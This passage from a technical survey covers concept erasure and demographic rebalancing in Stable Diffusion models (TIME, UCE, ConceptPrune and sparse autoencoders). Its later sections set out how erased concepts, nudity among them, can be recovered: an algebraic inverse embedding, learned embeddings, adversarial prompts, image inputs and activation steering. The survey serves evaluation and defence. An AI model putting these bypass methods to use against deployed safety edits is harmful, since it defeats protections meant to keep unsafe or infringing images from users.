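After ConceptPrune, the classifier recognised the gas pump, which the method should have preserved, in only 22.5% of images. Forget-It-All did much better but still lowered recognition of the kept objects by about 18 points.

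Forget-It-All selects weights more strictly than ConceptPrune. A weight's average score with the concept must exceed its average without it by more than one standard deviation, which excludes the small differences that ConceptPrune accepts. The score also accounts for how closely the hidden unit's activity matches the output it feeds. The method then counts how many target concepts selected each weight, and keeps any weight selected for at least 60% of the objects, because Deng and colleagues reason that such a weight contributes to image generation in general.

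An ablation with ten objects supports this. Pruning every selected weight left 1.6% of the erased objects recognisable and gave a CLIP score of 28.3 on ordinary captions. Sparing the widely shared weights raised the CLIP score to 29.5 and left 1.9% of the objects recognisable. The spared weights were only about 0.65% of those selected, so a very small group seems to matter a lot for image quality. Lowering the threshold to 40% spared more weights and raised recognition of the erased objects to 5.2%.

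Removing many concepts from one model remains a problem. ConceptPrune selects 1% to 3% of the second-layer weights for each concept, so removing 50 concepts would take out at least half of these weights if the selections didn't overlap. If they overlap, pruning removes fewer weights, but more of them are weights that several concepts need. Deng and colleagues could erase up to 45 ImageNet objects before image quality fell below the level they considered acceptable. They expect that erasing hundreds of concepts would require additional fine-tuning.

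### Switching off entries of the keys and values

In the LocoGen paper, Basu and colleagues tried to remove styles by switching off neurons in the few cross-attention layers that control style. Here a neuron is one entry of a key or value vector. They computed these vectors for prompts with and without an artist's style, using the embedding of the subject's last token. They ranked the entries by z-score, which measures how much an entry differs between the two groups of prompts relative to its spread.

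Basu and colleagues switched off the top 30, 50 or 100 of 1,280 neurons during generation in Stable Diffusion 1.5. This lowered the CLIP scores for several artists' styles. Removing more neurons weakened the style further but also made the pictures worse, which they attribute to neurons that carry information about other visual attributes.

Switching off entry $j$ has the same effect as setting row $j$ of the projection matrix to zero. It can therefore remove only directions that line up with single entries of the vector. Suppose vectors have two entries and a style lies along $(0.8, 0.6)$. Switching off the first entry leaves $(0, 0.6)$, so part of the style remains, and every other concept also loses its first entry. Switching off both entries removes the style along with everything else. PURE, which also multiplies the projections on the left, can remove the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$ and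 keep the direction at right angles to it.

The neurons in this experiment depend only on the text embeddings, so switching them off doesn't have the advantage of acting after text and image have mixed.

### One unit of a sparse autoencoder

A neuron that responds in several unrelated contexts is called polysemantic. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) describes sparse autoencoders as a way to break a network's activity into more interpretable features. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that represents a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large collection. These directions needn't align with individual neurons.

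He, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Neuron Works*, trained one on the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, using features $h$ from its ninth block. It has 3,072 units, of which only the 32 most active stay on:

$$Z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad h' = W_{\text{dec}}Z+b_{\text{pre}} .$$

Training makes the reconstruction $h'$ resemble $h$. The "single neuron" in the title is one of these 3,072 units and is not part of the image generator.

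To find the unit for nudity, He and colleagues had a language model write 100 pairs of prompts, such as "a photo of a naked woman" and "a photo of a woman". They discarded every unit that was active for the prompts without nudity. They scored each remaining unit by multiplying the number of tokens on which it was active by its average activity, and chose the unit with the highest score.

The edit subtracts that unit's direction from the text features before they condition the image:

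$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \beta\,Z_{c,i}\,d_i ,$$

where $d_i$ is the unit's column in $W_{\text{dec}}$ and $\beta$ sets the strength. $Z_{c,i}$ is the unit's activity for a list of words describing the concept, such as "nude" and "topless". As written, the formula doesn't depend on how active the unit is for the user's prompt. It therefore pushes the features away from nudity by a set amount, which is different from switching the unit off, and it also shifts the features of harmless prompts.

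Subtracting one direction lowered the count of exposed body parts on the I2P prompts from 646 to 25, compared with 66 for RECE. Using 20 units lowered it to 17. The side effects were modest, with the CLIP score on ordinary captions falling from 31.34 to 30.97 with one unit. The method was less effective for violence, lowering the share of violent images from 40.1% to 17.7%, compared with 14.2% for RECE.

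The nudity result is strong, but the training data may have helped. He and colleagues trained the autoencoder on 30,000 prompts from I2P, which is also the test set, and from a collection filtered for explicit content. Training on such text makes the autoencoder more likely to devote a unit to nudity. For guns and knives they show only example pictures, and they didn't test artists or celebrities, so it is unclear whether a particular painter would have a separate unit.

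Sparse autoencoders don't always separate concepts cleanly. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025), a study of language models, found units whose activity overlapped across concepts in both the original models and the autoencoders. It proposes suppressing a unit strongly only when its activity is in a range specific to the target concept.

*PEAK* (2026) points out that most methods based on sparse autoencoders intervene during generation and leave the model's weights unchanged. A user with the code can therefore remove them easily, as with AdaVD's added step.

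### What remains after pruning

ConceptPrune changes the weights but seldom disconnects a hidden unit completely. It selects weights row by row, so a unit can lose its strongest connections to some outputs and keep its connections to others. The remaining connections could still carry part of the concept.

Neurons that have only been deactivated can become active again. *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models* (2024) found that specially constructed prompts reactivated neurons linked to the erased concept in the ResNet blocks of models that had undergone erasure. Deleting connections offers more protection, but *Roots Beneath the Cut* (2026) found that the weights that remain after ConceptPrune can still hold enough information to partly restore an erased concept.

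In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that research has concentrated on finding the parts of a model responsible for a concept and neglected what to do with them. Their method, CeFlune, compares the activity of whole linear layers under a concept prompt and an empty prompt. It then retrains the layers that respond to the concept, to move their activity for the concept prompt towards the original model's activity for the empty prompt. Retraining is slower than pruning, but it lets the remaining weights adjust to the concept's removal.

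## Rebalancing gender, race and age with the same algebra

Orgad and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates a woman about 4% of the time for the prompt "a photo of a CEO". The formulas that erase a concept can also shift defaults like this one, but rebalancing is harder than erasing because its goal is a proportion over many images.

### One vector, many images

An erasure succeeds if the concept is missing from every picture, but a goal of half women and half men for a profession can only be judged across many pictures. The edit changes a prompt's keys and values in the same way every time, so only the random starting noise can lead the model to draw a woman in one picture and a man in the next. The edit therefore has to move the profession's keys and values to a point where the noise produces women and men about equally often.

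Based on probing experiments, Zaleska and colleagues argue that when a prompt leaves gender open, the choice originates in the starting noise, and that self-attention turns scattered cues such as hairstyle and lipstick into one consistent person.

A simple model shows how precise the edit must be. Let $m$ be a prompt's lean towards women and $u$ the contribution of the noise, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose the generator draws a woman whenever $m + u > 0$. The share of women is then $\Phi(m)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A share of 4% corresponds to $m = -1.75$, and a share between 45% and 55% requires $m$ to lie between $-0.13$ and $0.13$. The edit must therefore move $m$ by between 93% and 107% of the distance from $-1.75$ to zero. Overshooting by 20% may be acceptable when erasing a concept, but here it would produce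 a majority of women.

The wording of the prompt also shifts the balance. Orgad and colleagues got 36% women for "A painting of a baker" and 76% for "a baker in the workplace". In the simple model, those prompts have leans of −0.36 and 0.71. If an edit to "baker" shifts both by the same amount, it can at best leave them at about 30% and 70%, which average 50%.

### TIME: a separate λ for each profession

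To rebalance a profession, TIME redirects "A CEO" to "A female CEO", or "A nurse" to "A male nurse", always naming the gender that the model draws less often. At full strength, this edit would make that gender the new default. TIME therefore uses the ridge term to keep the edit partial, which weakens an erasure but here controls the gender balance.

Orgad and colleagues ran a binary search for each of 35 professions, adjusting $\lambda$ until "A photo of a CEO", for example, gave nearly equal numbers of women and men. They then tested five other prompts, such as "A CEO laughing", and used CLIP to classify the gender in each image. If $F$ is the percentage of women, the deviation from parity is

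$$\Delta = \frac{|F - 50|}{50},$$

which is 0 for equal shares and 1 when everyone has the same gender.

The chosen values of $\lambda$ ranged from 0.01 for the housekeeper to 1,000,000 for the clerk, and 29 of the 35 were at least 10,000. By the same rough estimate as for "a pack of roses", the 74 or so end and padding embeddings of "A CEO" would move halfway to their targets at a $\lambda$ of about 61,000. The search returned 60,000, which suggests that much of the edit's effect comes from the padding embeddings.

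The average deviation fell from 0.57 to 0.28. Women rose from 2.4% to 49.6% of farmers and fell from 99.2% to 56.0% of housekeepers. The edit overshot for other professions, taking teachers from 84.8% women to 35.2% and lawyers from 28.8% to 61.6%. The share of women among nurses hardly changed and was 92% after the edit.

All six professions that began with a deviation of 0.17 or less became less balanced. For counselors, the deviation rose from 0.10 to 0.32. The search balanced only one validation prompt, whose bias may have differed from that of the test prompts. When a profession is already close to parity, that mismatch can easily add more imbalance than the edit removes.

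Orgad and colleagues calculated each deviation from about 40 images, and even a perfectly balanced model would average about 0.13 on samples of that size. When they wrote "female" or "male" into the prompt at random, the unedited model scored 0.14. By lowering the score from 0.57 to 0.28, TIME therefore removed a larger share of the avoidable deviation than of the total.

### Spillover between professions

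Rebalancing all the professions in one model, with a single shared $\lambda$, reduced the average deviation only to 0.48, partly because different professions need edits of different strengths. The edits also affect other professions. When Orgad and colleagues edited "developer" to produce more women, the model also generated more female CEOs. Professions with the same stereotypical gender tended to affect each other most.

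This follows from the algebra, because professions have overlapping embeddings and every edit to a male-dominated one pushes in roughly the same direction, towards "female". The pushes add up and can carry a profession past an even gender split. The same reinforcement is harmless when many artists' names are all mapped to "art".

### UCE: adjusting the shift until the shares match

UCE starts from the profession's own embedding $c$ and adds a multiple of each attribute's embedding $a_i$, such as those of "male" and "female":

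$$v^* = W^{\text{old}}\,(c + \alpha_1a_1 + \alpha_2a_2 + \dots + \alpha_pa_p).$$

The solution for the new matrix is the same as for erasure. UCE can also handle several racial categories at once because its target can include any number of attributes, whereas TIME has only one destination prompt.

No formula gives the right $\alpha_i$, since they depend on what the finished images look like. Gandikota and colleagues find them with a loop:

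1. Generate images for every profession on the edit list and use CLIP to estimate the current share of each attribute.
2. If every share for a profession is within five percentage points of the desired share, move that profession to the preserve set.
3. For the remaining professions, set each $\alpha_i$ in proportion to the gap between the current and desired shares.
4. Solve for new key and value projections, then repeat.

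The published pseudocode appears to have a sign error in the third step. It sets $\alpha = \eta\,(R_{\text{curr}} - R_{\text{des}})$, where $\eta$ is a step size and the two $R$ terms are the current and desired shares. If 94% of CEOs are men and the goal is 50%, a positive $\eta$ gives "male" a coefficient of $+0.44\eta$ and "female" $-0.44\eta$, which would worsen the imbalance. The loop can work only if $\eta$ is negative or the subtraction is reversed.

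With the sign corrected, the shift for two genders is along $a_{\text{female}} - a_{\text{male}}$. Both sets of shares add up to 1, so the coefficients add up to zero. The shift is large when a profession is far from parity and shrinks as the profession approaches it. Once a profession is finished, the preserve set keeps it at its new outputs while the loop continues with the others.

Gandikota and colleagues tested the method on professions from WinoBias, a dataset built to study gender bias in language processing, with 250 images for each. They compared it with two methods that don't use this algebra on the attention weights. Concept Algebra manipulates the model's internal representations, and Debias-VL projects biased directions out of the text embedding. They also ran TIME in its original form and with UCE's preservation term. The table gives the deviation from parity:

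| Profession | Unedited | Concept Algebra | Debias-VL | TIME | TIME with preservation | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Carpenter | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| Nurse | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Developer | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Counselor | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
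| Average, all professions | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

Most of UCE's advantage over TIME comes from preservation, which alone lowers the average deviation from 0.44 to 0.31. The rest presumably comes from tuning each profession separately. UCE also remains effective when combined with other edits. The average deviation was 0.27 in a model that Gandikota and colleagues had also edited to erase artists and moderate nudity.

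A profession leaves the edit list only when its shares are within five points of the target, a deviation of 0.10, yet only 10 of the 36 professions in the full results are at or below that level. Developer remains at 0.51, and counselor, which was almost balanced at first, rises to 0.40. Chance is unlikely to explain deviations this large, because a balanced profession would seldom exceed 0.15 with 250 images. Later edits may have disturbed professions that had already passed, or the loop may have stopped before every profession passed. Some professions could also have passed by luck if the validation sample was small.

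### A rerun that reverses the ranking

*Minimal, Local, and Robust* (He, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) repeated TIME's test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found UCE less effective than TIME. The average deviation was 0.598 before editing, 0.308 after TIME and 0.385 after UCE. TIME's score is close to the 0.28 originally reported, but UCE's is much worse than its originally reported 0.22.

He and colleagues describe using 144 images per profession, but the percentages they give for UCE can't come from samples of that size. For example, women make up 34.62% of the generated CEOs and 31.03% of the farmers, and the simplest fractions that match are 9/26 and 9/29. If the samples were that small, chance alone would give a balanced model a deviation of about 0.15, so the comparison may understate how well UCE works.

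Their own method, EmbEdit, did best, with a deviation of 0.121. Writing a random gender into each prompt gave 0.097. EmbEdit leaves the attention layers alone and changes only the 768-number vector that represents "nurse" at the input to the text encoder. Gradient descent adjusts this vector until the encoder's output for the profession is close to its outputs for both genders. The loss is the sum of the squared distances to those outputs, so it is smallest at their average.

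In this test, the midpoint between two embeddings gave nearly equal shares of images, though a midpoint doesn't guarantee this. EmbEdit also avoids most spillover, because a prompt without the edited word passes through an unchanged model. Spillover can still occur when a word appears in several phrases. When He and colleagues changed "ice cream" to strawberry ice cream, a bucket of ice also turned red. An edit to "construction worker" could affect other kinds of worker in the same way.

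### Measuring race and age

Gandikota and colleagues show sample pictures in which professions become more racially diverse, but give no numbers. They argue that classifying race from images is difficult and error-prone for both CLIP and people. The paper by He and colleagues also relies on sample pictures, for the same reason. This choice is defensible, but readers cannot tell whether an edit reached the intended shares or overshot them.

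This is more of a problem for UCE, whose loop adjusts the $\alpha_i$ using estimated shares. A classifier too unreliable for reporting results would also be a poor guide for the edit.

Zaleska and colleagues report numbers for race and age, using FairFace, a classifier trained on a balanced set of faces. They divide age into under 20, 20 to 59, and 60 or over, and race into white, Black, Asian and Indian. Their measure, fairness discrepancy, is the Euclidean distance between the desired and observed shares of each group. If the goal is equal shares, a model that always draws the same group would score 0.71 for gender, 0.82 for age and 0.87 for race.

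Their method doesn't edit the weights. It takes the direction that their linear classifiers use to separate two groups, and adds a multiple of it to a layer's activity during generation. They compared adding it after self-attention and after cross-attention in the same blocks of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table also includes an earlier method that fine-tunes the model for fairness:

| Method | Gender | Age | Race |
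|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Steering after cross-attention | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
| Steering after self-attention | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |
| Fine-tuning for fairness | 0.050 | 0.746 | 0.198 |

Self-attention is clearly the better place for this kind of steering, although the comparison is somewhat biased in its favour because Zaleska and colleagues chose blocks whose self-attention layers predicted the attribute well. The age results also show that a method can nearly balance gender while leaving another attribute unchanged. The unedited model's age score is close to the worst possible because almost everyone it generates is a young or middle-aged adult.

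Steering has another advantage over a weight edit. Zaleska and colleagues choose a group at random for each batch of images and steer the whole batch towards it. Because the random choice happens outside the model, they don't have to find the strength at which the noise could produce either group. They can steer strongly as long as each group gets chosen.

Cross-attention still has potential. *EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) steers its activity separately for each image, using directions computed from contrasting prompts. The paper reports cutting the average gap from parity by up to 87% across Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, SDXL and SANA. *DebFilter* (2026) shifts the cross-attention values with a fixed offset for gender, age or both. Neither method needs training, but both are as easy to remove as AdaVD's added step.

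### Attributes that bring others with them

Rebalancing one attribute can unbalance another. UCE adds the whole embedding of an attribute, including whatever gender the model associates with it. Gandikota and colleagues found that men appeared in 48% of 100 images generated for "a black person", compared with 96% for "a native american person". If an edit made a fifth of a profession's images Native American, with men in 96% of those and half of the rest, men would make up 59% of the total.

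A set of images can be half women and evenly divided by race yet show one racial group only as men. To prevent this, an editor has to set targets for combinations of attributes. *LightFair* (2025) sets them for six combinations of gender and race. It trains one LoRA for each attribute in the text encoder, loads both together, and reports balanced results across the combinations in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1. An earlier approach, described in *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025), fine-tunes the cross-attention weights so that the attributes interfere less.

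Ordinary words also carry associations. Gandikota and colleagues found that the prompt "person" produced 50% men, while "successful person" produced 88%. An edit that balances only the name of a profession may therefore fail when a user adds an adjective.

The unwanted changes can extend beyond people. In *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) used the prompt "face of successful man with his house" and found that when UCE changed the man's race, the house behind him changed too. This could introduce a new stereotype, for example if some groups consistently got poorer houses. Park and colleagues propose a form of attention meant to change the person and leave the surroundings alone.

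### CLIP as judge and gender as two categories

UCE uses CLIP to adjust the edit and then to score it, so an edit could in principle score well without changing what people see. Orgad and colleagues dropped the profession "mover" from the test because CLIP couldn't classify the images as male or female.

He and colleagues had people check 100 of CLIP's gender labels, paying particular attention to short-haired women and long-haired men, and found no errors. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be about 3%, but that is too small to explain the differences between the methods. The check did not cover race or age.

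A more basic objection is that these tests include only two genders. Orgad and colleagues, Gandikota and colleagues and He and colleagues all acknowledge that this leaves out non-binary people. The first two groups add that depicting non-binary people with a particular appearance could create new stereotypes. UCE's formula could easily include a third attribute, but the edit can only use the appearance the model already associates with that attribute's name, and the loop needs a classifier meant to identify the group by sight. Both requirements risk producing the stereotypes that the researchers want to avoid.

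### Whether equal shares are the right goal

UCE accepts any target proportions, so an editor could match a country's employment statistics instead of using equal shares. The choice depends on what the images are for. Someone illustrating a report on today's workforce may want the images to reflect it, while someone illustrating a children's book about possible careers has good reason not to. A weight edit sets the same proportions for every user of the model. Orgad and colleagues aim for equal numbers because they want the model to stop assuming a gender.

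That reasoning is harder to apply to race, where the shares depend on how the editor divides people up. Gandikota and colleagues list White, Black, American Indian, Native American and Asian. American Indian and Native American largely describe the same people, so equal shares would give them 40% of the images. Vardhana, Lolla and Biswas (2026), in *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, object that UCE needs its attributes listed in advance, which is difficult for a prompt such as a peaceful scene, where it isn't clear which categories matter. Their method generates 2,000 images for a prompt, groups them by visual similarity and steers new batches towards a more even spread across the groups. This finds patterns nobody thought to list, but it also means that a clustering algorithm determines what gets balanced.

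### Prompts that already state a gender

A rebalanced model should still draw a woman when the user asks for one. Orgad and colleagues tested this after editing professions towards men. Prompts of the form "a female [profession]" produced women in 99.7% of images, down from 100% before the edit. The corresponding figure for edits towards women fell from 94% to 88.4%.

The strongest example in favour of editing the model is the prompt "a pregnant doctor". After TIME had rebalanced "physician", the model drew only women for this prompt, whereas inserting "male" or "female" at random would sometimes request a pregnant man. On ordinary prompts, random insertion came closer to parity than either closed-form edit did, so a company that controls every prompt may not need to change the weights, but it would have to recognise when the rest of a prompt already implies a gender.

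## Routes by which an erased concept can still be reached

A closed-form edit changes what the model generates for the prompts the editor targeted. Researchers mostly have to test whether other inputs still produce the concept. But TIME and UCE act on every text embedding through a single map $M$, so for these methods researchers can derive part of the answer algebraically.

### Reversing the map

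For one target $c$ and one anchor $c^*$, TIME's map and its determinant are

$$M = I + \frac{(c^*-c)\,c^\top}{\lambda+\|c\|^2}, \qquad \det M = \frac{\lambda + c^\top c^*}{\lambda+\|c\|^2}.$$

The edited projections are $W^{\text{old}}M$, and $M$ normally has an inverse because its determinant is zero only if $c^\top c^*$ equals $-\lambda$ exactly. The input $M^{-1}c$ therefore gives $W^{\text{old}}c$, the same keys and values that the original model computed for the target. The same input works in every layer. If all the embeddings of the prompt and of the empty prompt are first multiplied by $M^{-1}$, the edited model generates exactly the image that the original would have generated.

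The embedding that does this may be unlike anything the text encoder produces. Working out the inverse gives

$$M^{-1}c = c + \frac{\|c\|^2}{\lambda + c^\top c^*}\,(c-c^*).$$

In the two-dimensional example, with target $(1, 0)$, anchor $(0, 1)$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the result is $(11, -10)$, the same very long embedding that RECE's search finds without its length penalty. If the target and anchor have the same length and $\lambda$ is negligible, the embedding is $\sqrt{2/\rho^2-1}$ times as long as the target, where $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between them. This is 14 times at $\rho = 0.1$ and 1.5 times at $\rho = 0.8$. An anchor closer to the target therefore makes the erased concept easier to reach, because the embedding required is shorter.

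A preserve set can have the same effect. Let $C = C_PC_P^\top + \lambda I$, where the columns of $C_P$ are the preserved embeddings, and define $s = c^\top C^{-1}c$ and $g = c^\top C^{-1}c^*$. Then

$$M^{-1}c = c + \frac{s}{1+g}\,(c-c^*).$$

Protecting the neighbour $(0.8, 0.6)$ lowers $s$ from 10 to 4.2 and $g$ from 0 to −4.4. The embedding that restores the target becomes $(-0.24, 1.24)$, which has ordinary length and is only 11 degrees from the anchor. This corresponds to an effect seen with UCE, where the edit gave the anchor roughly the target's old keys and values.

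Two dimensions exaggerate the effect because they give the edit so few directions to use. If the anchor lies in a third dimension, away from both the target and the neighbour, $g$ stays at zero and the embedding is $(5.2, 0, -4.2)$. That is still less than half as long as it would be without the preserve set, because protecting the neighbour weakens the edit. Preservation can thus make an erased concept easier to reach, but when $g$ is close to −1, the required embedding becomes very long. Even an embedding of ordinary length may not match any actual prompt, since the encoder can produce only certain vectors.

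The argument fails for several kinds of edit:

- **A singular map.** An edit that deletes a direction completely, with no other concept to protect, gives $M$ a determinant of zero. Embeddings that differ only along that direction then produce the same keys and values.
- **Edits that differ between matrices.** CASE (first called PURE) computes a separate operator for each layer, and LocoEdit changes only a few layers. SPEED changes only the value projections, so an embedding that restored the old values would disturb the keys.
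- **Trained additions.** MACE trains a separate LoRA for each matrix, so its layers generally share no map to invert.

These exceptions rule out a single exact input for all layers. An approximate one may still work.

Tokens other than the concept's name, descriptions that avoid the name, and embeddings that no normal prompt produces all pass through the edited matrices, but the edit may not redirect them. Some newer models also have a text path that bypasses those matrices, and an input image can supply the concept without any text. All these routes depend on the unedited blocks, which may still be able to generate the concept.

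### Other tokens and other words

The text encoder copies a name's meaning into later tokens, as the puppy experiment in the MACE paper showed. *TRCE* (2025) used prompts for a person without clothes and switched off the attention to more and more of the end-token embeddings, including the padding copies. Nudity appeared even when only one or two were active, so an edit that catches most of these vectors can still fail.

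A description can avoid the name altogether. For the *EMMA* benchmark, Wei and colleagues had ChatGPT write five long descriptions of each concept, and they generated 30 images per prompt. The table gives the share of images in which a classifier recognised the concept:

| Concepts | Prompt | Unedited model | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Name | 94.3% | 17.4% | 1.4% |
| Objects | Long description | 76.8% | 26.2% | 29.5% |
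| Celebrities | Name | 89.7% | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Celebrities | Long description | 7.5% | 0.3% | 2.4% |
| Art styles | Name | 67.8% | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| Art styles | Long description | 10.9% | 6.0% | 6.9% |
| Brand logos | Name | 42.7% | 6.4% | 10.2% |
| Brand logos | Long description | 15.8% | 11.5% | 10.5% |
| Unsafe content | Name | 52.9% | 37.6% | 18.6% |
| Unsafe content | Long description | 39.4% | 33.3% | 34.5% |

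When a prompt describes an erased object instead of naming it, UCE and MACE both still prevent more than 60% of the appearances that the description would otherwise produce, but MACE loses the large advantage it has over UCE on names. Descriptions rarely produce an erased celebrity, because even the original model rarely draws the right person from one. Unsafe content is the worst case, because the original model often produces it from a description and neither edit lowers the rate by more than about six percentage points.

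### Embeddings that no normal prompt produces

Pham and colleagues showed in 2023 that learned embeddings can bring back concepts that several erasure methods had supposedly removed. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu and colleagues used such embeddings in one of several independent tests of whether a method redirects the model's guidance or destroys its knowledge of the concept. They expected the concept to return when the right input or context bypasses the redirection, but not when the knowledge has been destroyed.

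The table gives the share of images in which a classifier found the erased concept, averaged over ten objects and three styles. The last row covers unrelated concepts, so higher is better there.

| Test | Unedited model | UCE | RECE | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the name | not reported | 4.4% | 4.0% | 0.6% |
| Adversarial prompt | not reported | 26.8% | 7.2% | 6.5% |
| Learned embedding | not reported | 71.2% | 58.2% | 0.6% |
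| Extra noise during generation | not reported | 21.9% | 13.0% | 2.7% |
| Completing a picture after 5 of 50 steps | 78.0% | 42.7% | 36.5% | 1.1% |
| Completing a picture after 10 of 50 steps | 78.0% | 62.1% | 45.4% | 3.2% |
| Filling in a masked picture | 77.7% | 69.1% | 68.2% | 61.7% |
| Unrelated concepts | not reported | 75.0% | 71.7% | 52.2% |

RECE repeatedly erases embeddings that still produce the concept. It resists adversarial prompts far better than UCE, but its advantage against learned embeddings is much smaller. Its few rounds of erasure cover some of the directions that lead back to the concept, but the search for a learned embedding can find others.

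Learning an embedding from pictures of the target doesn't by itself give a model the ability to draw it. When the concept had been erased with gradient ascent, the same search brought it back in only 0.6% of images. This control is imperfect, because gradient ascent also damaged the model's drawing of unrelated concepts. The other two methods that kept the search's success rate below 10% had similar side effects, with accuracy on unrelated concepts of 53% and 60%.

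In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) compared embeddings learned on the edited model with embeddings learned on the original. They erased the ten CIFAR-10 classes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and checked for them with an object detector. With plain prompts, UCE lowered the detection rate from 96.1% to 18.5%. Embeddings learned on the edited model raised the rate to 90.4%, but those learned on the original raised it only to 35.7%.

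The embedding map explains this difference well. An embedding learned on the original model probably resembles the target's embedding, so the edit redirects much of it. But a search on the edited model can approach $M^{-1}c$, which compensates for the edit.

The lack of a shared map offers little protection in practice. ESD-x trains the cross-attention weights by gradient descent, so its layers share no exact inverse, yet learned embeddings restored the concept in 65.9% of images in tests by Lu and colleagues. Moon and colleagues report similar results for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where learned embeddings succeeded in 78.9% of cases against MACE and 51.4% against UCE, even though MACE had suppressed nudity better on plain prompts. The rate was 32.4% against CURE. It was still 23.2% against CASE, even though CASE had no concepts to keep in this test and so deleted the recorded directions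 from every edited layer's keys and values, whatever the text input.

### Text that avoids the edited matrices

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, text reaches the U-Net only through the cross-attention key and value projections. SDXL also adds a summary of the prompt, the pooled embedding, to the signal that encodes the current denoising step. When a prompt names an erased painter, some of the name's meaning therefore still reaches SDXL's U-Net after a cross-attention edit.

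The evidence for the pooled embedding as a route is indirect. When Novello and Tonello erased Van Gogh from SDXL with UCE, the CLIP score for his name fell only from 33.8 to 33.6. But SPACE did better with the same matrices, so the pooled embedding can't be the only reason the score barely changed.

A cleaner test would give the unedited SDXL a pooled embedding from one prompt and cross-attention embeddings from another. If the pooled embedding determined the style, no cross-attention edit could fully remove it. If the cross-attention embeddings determined it, the incomplete erasure would be due to UCE's choice of directions.

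### Pictures as inputs

Many image generators also accept a picture, which they alter or complete. The picture reaches the U-Net as image features and never passes through $W_k$ or $W_v$. Lu and colleagues used this route in a completion test, in which the original model ran the first five of 50 steps and the edited model finished the picture. The picture is still mostly noise after five steps, yet the model edited with UCE completed it as the erased concept 42.7% of the time. The original model must have fixed some of the layout by then, but the edited model had to supply most of the detail. This is good evidence that UCE leaves the model able to draw the concept.

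Resistance to one kind of input doesn't guarantee resistance to another. STEREO combines a search for adversarial prompts with fine-tuning. Learned embeddings recovered the erased concept from its edited model only 6.3% of the time, but the concept appeared in 21.2% of images when the original model ran the first ten steps and the edited model finished the rest.

The classifier score is less useful for inpainting, in which the model fills a masked part of a picture, because Lu and colleagues ran the classifier on the whole image, including the unmasked part that already showed the concept. Even gradient ascent scored 61.7%, not far below the unedited model's 77.7%. CLIP scores for the masked area alone, which are more informative, were 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for UCE, 26.3 for RECE and 22.7 for STEREO. By this measure, the two closed-form edits, UCE and RECE, weakened the model's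 ability to fill in the concept, but less than STEREO did.

Weng and colleagues also tested latent inversion, a common image-editing technique that finds starting noise from which a model will approximately redraw a given picture. With an empty prompt, the model edited with UCE reproduced the erased object in 94.9% of cases. Even when the prompt named the target, the rate stayed above 50% for all three methods they tested.

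The 94.9% figure is alarming for an image-editing service but is weak evidence of what the model retains, because the starting noise encodes the picture and a model might reproduce an object that was never in its training data. Weng and colleagues propose a defence that locates the target with attention maps and replaces that part of the half-finished picture with fresh noise. This lowered UCE's rate to 54.4%. The defence runs during generation, so anyone with the code could remove it.

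### The blocks that the edit leaves alone

Basu and colleagues had already found through causal tracing that many ResNet and self-attention blocks can bring a concept back. Tests by Lu and colleagues support the idea that these blocks matter. Learned embeddings restored the concept in 65.9% of images with ESD-x but only 31.8% with ESD-u, which trains everything in the U-Net except cross-attention. Changing the other blocks therefore made recovery much less common, while accuracy on unrelated concepts was almost the same, at 71.3% with ESD-x and 70.4% with ESD-u.

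One test keeps the prompt and adds random noise at each denoising step, so that generation explores more possible pictures without any new information about the target. After erasure with UCE, the concept appeared in 21.9% of the selected images. Each selected image had the highest CLIP score among several runs, which helps explain why the rate exceeds the 4.4% for plain prompts. Two ordinary samplers that add randomness gave 17% and 18% in the same comparison, so the unusual amount of noise contributed little.

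Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, tested the unedited blocks more directly, by changing the U-Net's activity while it draws. They examined six erasure methods and 13 concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, in four stages:

1. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in the target, such as a cat and a dog in the same scene. They kept only the cases where the original model drew the target and the edited model didn't.
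2. They selected three places in the U-Net where the original model's activity responded most to the target. They did this under two different ranking rules and ran the whole audit once for each.
3. At each place they trained a sparse autoencoder on the original model's activity, then picked the ten features whose response to the target had weakened most after the edit.
4. They added a fixed direction built from those features to the edited model's activity and tested it on scenes they had not used to choose it. As a control, they used random features with the same strengths.

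A concept counted as recovered if a detector found it at least 20 percentage points more often than with the control and a statistical test confirmed the difference. Of the 78 combinations of method and concept, 67 had enough usable cases, and in 40 of those the concept was recovered under at least one ranking rule. Recovery was more common for objects and nudity (26 of 28 combinations) than for styles and copyrighted content (14 of 39).

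| Concept | UCE | SPEED | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 76% | 72% | 62% |
| Truck | 62% | 71% | 34% |
| Fire hydrant | 92% | 100% | 56% |
| Bicycle | 100% | not tested | 100% |
| Nudity | 59% | 74% | 77% |
| Spider-Man | 55% | not tested | 3% |
| Pikachu | 0% | 21% | 6% |
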